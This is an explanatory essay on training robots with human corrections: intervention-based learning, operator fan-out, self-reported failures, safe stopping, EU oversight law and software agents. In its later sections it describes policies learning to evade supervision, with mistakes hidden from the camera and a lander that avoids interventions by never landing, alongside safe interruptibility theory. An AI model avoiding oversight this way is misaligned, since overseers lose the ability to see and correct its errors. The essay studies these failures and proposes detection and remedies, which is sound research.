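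With only ten trials per policy, the five-point difference could be chance, but the gap in time is too large for that. This comparison covers only one task, though. On four tasks, including folding a towel and aligning a stamp, the method also improved the policy more than the same number of frames of ordinary handheld demonstrations did. Each frame took longer to collect, because people had to wait for disagreements.

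Collecting corrections this way is fast, but the policy never acts in HIL-UMI, so the corrections do not start from its own mistakes. A person moves the gripper through situations that a competent person would reach, and the system finds only the places where the policy would go wrong from there. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a robot kept pushing a cube into a corner. HIL-UMI would miss a case like this unless the person thought to start there. The gripper also records position, angle and opening but not force, and it cannot reproduce the stiffness or limited reach of a robot arm. A company might collect most corrections with HIL-UMI and keep robot takeovers for failures that appear only on the robot.

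### From movements to instructions

All three methods reduce the skill or equipment needed to help a robot, but the first two may do little to raise fan-out because they do not shorten the time an operator spends working out what went wrong. In the earlier packing example, an operator needed 20 seconds to understand a problem and ten seconds to fix it, which gave a fan-out of about ten. If a spoken instruction or a sketch halved the time for the fix, the total would fall from 30 seconds to 25 and the fan-out would rise to about 12.

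Simpler forms of guidance could change who corrects robots and where they do it. A spoken instruction can come from far away, like the advice Waymo's agents send from the Philippines. The owner of a home robot could also coach it in person, so no stranger would have to look through its cameras. This would lower the company's costs mostly because customers would be teaching the robot for free. Many customers would accept that for a new chore, but not for the same mistake every week.

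Robots will probably need human help with their movements for longest in tasks that involve delicate contact. Bahety and colleagues' method, which infers the reason behind a correction, does not cover contact forces either. But steering the robot by hand may not be the best way to fix errors in these tasks. On the Ethernet plug task, practice with reinforcement learning made a robot faster than expert teleoperators, so people may end up judging and resetting the robot's attempts instead of demonstrating the task.

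Pretraining on video does not remove human input either. A million hours of video is about 500 years of one person's full-time work, recorded while people were folding and cooking instead of operating robots. The evidence so far suggests that human input is mostly changing form, with people teleoperating robots less and providing more instructions, sketches and recordings of their own work. Teleoperation is still necessary for movements that a policy cannot yet make on request, and DYNA-2 still needed robot data for each of its 14 tasks, though sometimes only about ten minutes.

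## Human oversight as robot controllers become more capable

As people move from steering robots to instructing and judging them, they take on work that better policies will take longer to replace. The need for teaching, rescue and safety supervision will shrink at different rates. A policy can outperform its teacher on one task and still need rescuing on another, and the law may require a supervisor for a robot that has not failed in months.

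### When the policy acts better than the person

A correction helps only if the person does better than the policy would have done from the same position. Suppose a person who takes over a half-folded shirt finishes it properly 95% of the time. Copying that person helps a policy that finishes 60% of such shirts on its own, but harms one that finishes 98%.

Overall success rates don't show when a policy reaches that point. A policy that folds 99% of shirts well may still fail on every shirt with a hood, and a person can teach it that case even if they fold ordinary shirts worse than it does. People then need to teach only the situations where the policy is still weak, which take longer to find as they become rarer.

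Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 human corrective actions with what the finished policy would have done and found the corrections were no better. The comparison may be biased toward the policy because it relies on an RL-trained network, which may favor the kinds of solution that RL finds.

A person can also correct one part of a movement well and another part poorly. *BEE* (2026) describes a method that predicts how a person would correct a VLA's proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. Training then weights each direction by the inverse of the variance, which holds the policy close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and gives it freedom where they vary. If people's corrections to a plug vary by 1 millimeter sideways and 5 millimeters along the approach, the sideways direction gets 25 times the weight. The method scored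 91.2% on average, against 57.5% for the better of two alternatives, and needed the fewest interventions on every real-world task.

### Why judging lasts longer than demonstrating

People can often see that a task has gone wrong without being able to do it better themselves. A passenger can tell that a driver is drifting out of lane without knowing how to drive. On the Ethernet task, the robot became faster than expert teleoperators, but the teleoperators could still see whether the plug was in.

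*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases a training method on this difference. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, so nobody has to define success. RL then also penalizes the earlier actions that led to the intervention. If each step of delay reduces a penalty's weight by 1%, an action that leads to a takeover 50 steps later still counts as about −0.6. The person's movements need not be good, because the policy does not have to copy them.

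Simulated tests of RLIF used one program to decide when to intervene and another to supply the corrective movements. On a one-legged hopping robot, the program that supplied the movements scored about 15% of the reference expert's level. The policy trained with RLIF reached 108% of that level, while one trained with HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, reached 25%. RLIF depends on good judgment about when to step in, since results usually got worse when interventions came at random moments. In a test where a robot hand turned a pen and the corrector was very poor, random timing lowered the score from 64% to 28%.

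On a real arm with a human supervisor, the method reached 100% success at fitting a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, after six rounds totaling 20 minutes. It reached 95% at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

Some judgments will stay with people however good the policy gets, because they concern what the customer wants. A robot may fold faster and more evenly than its owner, but the owner still decides whether the towels should be folded in thirds.

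Human judgment fails when the person cannot see the result that matters. A packed box can look perfect and contain the wrong item, and a dishwasher can look well loaded until a glass chips. If people reward attempts that look right, training will reinforce those attempts even when they are wrong, as it does with a faulty reward model.

Judging a policy's performance also takes more work as policies improve. Suppose engineers want to confirm that a new version halves the failure rate, with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement). If the failure rate falls from 50% to 25%, they need about 55 attempts with each version. If it falls from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 4,700 with each. At a minute per attempt, somebody would have to score more than 150 hours of nearly flawless work. Companies will want to automate the scoring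 with software, which people will then have to check.

### Rare failures and the people who watch for them

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that when designers automate most of a job, they leave the operator with the parts they could not automate. The operator still needs the old skills in rare, crucial moments but no longer practices them during ordinary work, which becomes exhausting monitoring. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation, even though they seem to have less to do.

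Robot operators could lose much of their practice as policies become more reliable. Suppose one person covers 20 robots and each needs help once an hour, so the operator handles 160 problems in an eight-hour shift. If one problem in 100 involves a gripper jammed around something fragile, the operator sees this more than once a shift. If the policy then becomes 100 times as reliable, the operator sees it about once every three months.

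A company can restore operators' practice at handling problems by giving each operator 2,000 robots, which would again produce 160 problems a shift. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies less to a large remote team, such as Waymo's, than to a worker assigned to one machine or the owner of a home robot. However, an operator with 2,000 robots would stay skilled at rescuing them but could not watch them all continuously.

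As a policy improves, a person watching it will also make more unnecessary takeovers for each useful one. Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake in one attempt in 1,000, and the watcher wrongly expects a mistake in 1% of the others. The watcher will then make about ten unnecessary takeovers for every necessary one. That gives the watcher good reason to wait longer next time, which will sometimes be the wrong choice.

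Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded about 200,000 steps across 24 simulated training runs and found that volunteers intervened mainly after a stretch without progress. They built a simple model in which a person becomes likely to intervene when the robot's progress over recent steps falls below a threshold. Six training methods ranked in the same order with simulated supervisors that followed this model as with real ones.

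If supervisors react mainly to a lack of progress, they will help a robot that keeps failing to grasp a pair of trousers but may overlook one that is smoothly doing the wrong thing, such as carrying a wool sweater to a hot dryer.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tried to give the operator more warning. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds in the real workspace and refreshes it every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it. The headset keeps showing what the policy would do, so the operator can see when it is safe to hand back control. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the operator's actions to the rejected plan.

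The method was tested on four real tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five correction episodes in each condition, a small policy averaged 70.3% success with the method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. A pretrained VLA averaged 76.9% and 57.8%, respectively. Policies trained on the early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. This fits the result from Genie Centurion, in which weak policies gained more from learning to recover and strong ones gained more from learning to succeed the first time.

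The experiment shows that earlier takeovers can produce better training data, but it measured the policies, not the operators' alertness. The comparison changed both the preview and the training method, so the preview may account for only part of the gain. An operator studying a path displayed in the air is still attending to one robot all the time.

### Robots that call for help

One answer to Bainbridge is for the robot to monitor itself and call a person when it needs help, as Waymo's cars and Woowa's delivery robots already do. In most methods for training robots with human help, though, the person decides when to step in, and the policy cannot tell when an attempt is making no progress, as Lin and colleagues point out. In the first version of their system, a separate learned module estimates the value of continuing and triggers a takeover when progress stalls for long enough.

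A robot that calls for help has to detect its own failures without raising too many false alarms. Suppose a robot fails at 100 of 10,000 jobs, detects 90 of those failures, and also calls for help on 2% of the jobs that are going well. It makes about 288 calls, and ten failures go unnoticed. If the policy becomes ten times as reliable but its failure detection does not improve, it makes about 209 calls. Failures fall by 90%, but the operators' work falls by only 27% because nearly all the calls are now false alarms.

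The failures that remain may also be harder to recognize. Suppose the same robot learns to fix 81 of its 90 recognizable failures by itself and learns nothing about the ten it cannot recognize. It now fails 19 times in 10,000 jobs instead of 100, but it recognizes fewer than half of those failures. Companies that train robots on their calls for help would produce this pattern, because a failure that triggers no call never enters the training data. To find the missed failures, companies need evidence from outside the robot, such as customer complaints or people who check a random sample of finished jobs.

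A detector that flags lack of progress has the same weakness as a human supervisor. It will catch a robot that is stuck, but it would need information about how heat shrinks wool to catch one that is putting a wool sweater in a hot dryer.

### Stopping is not always safe

Once a supervisor notices a problem, they need a safe way to act on it. An emergency stop cuts the power to an industrial arm bolted to the floor, and all motion ends. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that a humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting it makes the robot collapse, possibly onto someone. Engineers therefore usually have a humanoid stand still with its arms at its sides before they switch it off. Even that can be dangerous if the floor is slippery, people are close or the robot is holding something.

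Changliu Liu, Yifan Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon worked with Siemens to find out when a humanoid can stop safely. They searched in simulation for rare states from which the robot could not stop without harm, and used them to build a monitor that warns the operator when the robot is approaching one. Siemens demonstrated it on a commercial robot a little over four feet tall. The monitor could make supervision more reliable, because a person may not know when pressing the stop button has become unsafe. But the supervisor sometimes has to act on a warning before anything has gone wrong, which is harder to justify when the robot rarely fails.

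### What a policy learns from being interrupted

Training can change how a policy responds to supervision. RLIF penalizes interventions, on the assumption that people intervene because of mistakes. But a person intervenes only after noticing a mistake, so leaving aside needless takeovers,

intervention rate = error rate × share of errors noticed

A policy can lower its intervention rate by making fewer errors or by making errors that people are less likely to notice. Suppose a robot can pack boxes in two ways. In the first, it makes a mistake in 10% of boxes and the operator catches 90% of the mistakes. In the second, it makes a mistake in 20% of boxes, but its arm blocks the camera and the operator catches only 30% of the mistakes. The intervention rates are 9% and 6%, so training on interventions alone favors the second method, even though it makes mistakes twice as often. This can happen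 even if the policy has no concept of a supervisor, because training strengthens the movements that led to fewer takeovers.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrated a related problem in simulation. A program supervised a lunar lander and intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the lander learned to avoid the ground altogether, which ended the interventions but meant that it never landed.

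They explain the result by how much information the interventions contain. If a supervisor steps in whenever the policy departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids interventions. But many policies, including useless ones, avoid them if the supervisor only prevents one particular accident. A supervisor who relaxes as the robot improves and steps in only to prevent damage moves toward the second case.

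Their remedy is to keep the policy near the one it started with. Training maximizes

score = −(interventions) − ω × (distance from the original policy)

where ω sets how strongly the second term counts. The original policy, trained on demonstrations, contains information about the task that the interventions leave out, and the lander trained this way learned to land. The method also held up better than RLIF when the simulated supervisor reacted late or made mistakes. It depends on a useful starting point, however. When the researchers started with a policy that had learned only from interventions, it succeeded in nearly half its attempts and further training hardly changed that.

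Generalist policies have an advantage here because they start with a lot of information about tasks. Engineers can also keep a reward for completing the task. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes the steps just before an intervention, but counts only a limited number of interventions per attempt and keeps the penalty small relative to the reward for success. For example, if success added 1 to the reward and each intervention subtracted 0.1, up to three times, a robot that succeeded after three interventions would still receive 0.7, more than a robot that avoided intervention by doing nothing.

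Rewarding corrections can cause the opposite problem. Teegavarapu and colleagues' work on bonuses shows that a policy may learn to favor mistakes that lead a person to help.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep human interruptions from influencing what an agent learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore yields about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the boxes carried in.

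They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it during training, it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. For simple agents with a finite number of situations, their proof rests on these conditions:

- The interruption works as a temporary override of the agent's own actions, so that the agent does not learn it as a feature of its surroundings.
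- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and can always get from any situation to any other.
- The override sometimes fails to take effect, so that the agent can explore, and its probability of taking effect rises toward 100% over time.
- The learning rule does not count the forced actions as the agent's own choices.

The last condition separates two standard learning rules. Both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

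Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

When a person forces a stop, Sarsa uses the value of the stop to update its estimate of whatever came before, which lowers that estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the best action the agent could have taken, so the stop has no lasting effect on its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the value of the action the agent would have chosen. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without such value estimates, can be made safely interruptible as easily.

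These conditions are hard to meet on a physical robot. No factory would install an emergency stop that sometimes failed to work when pressed, and a robot that has broken a glass cannot undo it. The guarantee also applies only after unlimited learning, while companies care about how a robot behaves in the near term.

Safe interruptibility has a deeper conflict with teaching by correction, because a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from the fact that someone interrupted it, while RLIF learns only from that fact. A company could train on corrections and leave out emergency stops, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted recordings is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a robot carries glasses too fast, and in one attempt out of ten a supervisor stops it just before a collision. If engineers delete those attempts, the remaining recordings show fast carrying succeeding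 every time.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" notes that a robot should sometimes plan for an interruption. For example, if its owner switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down any glass it is holding before then.

So far, the evidence for policies that evade supervision comes from theory and simulation. Luo and colleagues penalized interventions on a real robot arm and got good policies, but only on two short tasks where the supervisor watched closely and could see every mistake. Humanoid's factory robots apparently learned to avoid triggering their automatic force limit, which was desirable because the force itself was the harm. The risk should grow when interventions depend on the impression a person gets from watching day-long work through a camera. Anyone who trains on interventions can test for evasion by having other people inspect finished jobs. If interventions fall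 while the inspectors find just as many faults, the policy has learned to avoid interventions without doing better work.

### Legal duties that do not depend on success

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, as the law defines them, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and can override or stop them. The oversight measures should match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, but the duty applies however high the system's success rate is.

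The law now applies to robots less directly. A regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties and exempted machinery from most of them, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in other regulated products. Machinery must comply with the separate Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI.

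Those additions must reflect the AI Act's main obligations, including risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). A warehouse robot's maker will therefore have to meet these kinds of duties, but their exact wording will come from the Commission's additions, not Article 14.

The Machinery Regulation also has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as self-driving warehouse carts. They provide for a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor, alerts them to dangerous situations and lets them stop the machine or bring it to a safe state. The machine must not run while this function is inactive, however reliable it has been.

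These rules cover equipment more than staff numbers. A company could probably comply with one supervisor for many machines if the alerts work, so compliance also depends on whether a machine can recognize danger. Technical standards for testing that ability may take time to develop. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

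### Learned controllers beyond robots

Much of this also applies to systems without bodies. A program that learns to write software or manage a company's purchases can become better than the people who correct it. If it learns to fix the failures it recognizes, its remaining failures will increasingly be ones it does not recognize. If its training penalizes human intervention, it can learn to avoid whatever prompts people to intervene. Orseau and Armstrong's proof concerns learning agents in general, with the warehouse robot as an example.

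The favorable evidence from robots transfers less well to software agents. Weave's specialists can fix a garment in seconds because they can see the problem, the cloth stays put and nothing they do makes it worse. A software agent may take hundreds of actions while its supervisor reads about the first, and a subtle error in a contract can stay hidden for years. A company can also run only as many robots as it owns, but it can start thousands of copies of a program within minutes, and each can repeat the same mistake.

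Software is easier to supervise than a humanoid robot in one respect, because a program does not fall over when someone stops it. But stopping it partway through a task can still leave the work in a dangerous state, for example if it has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another. Like a humanoid, it needs to return to a known safe state before it stops.

How far the experience with robots applies to software depends mostly on whether a person can still fix an error after it is made. A program that drafts letters for a person to review resembles a laundry robot, because its mistakes can be fixed before the letters are sent, but a program that sends the letters itself removes that chance.
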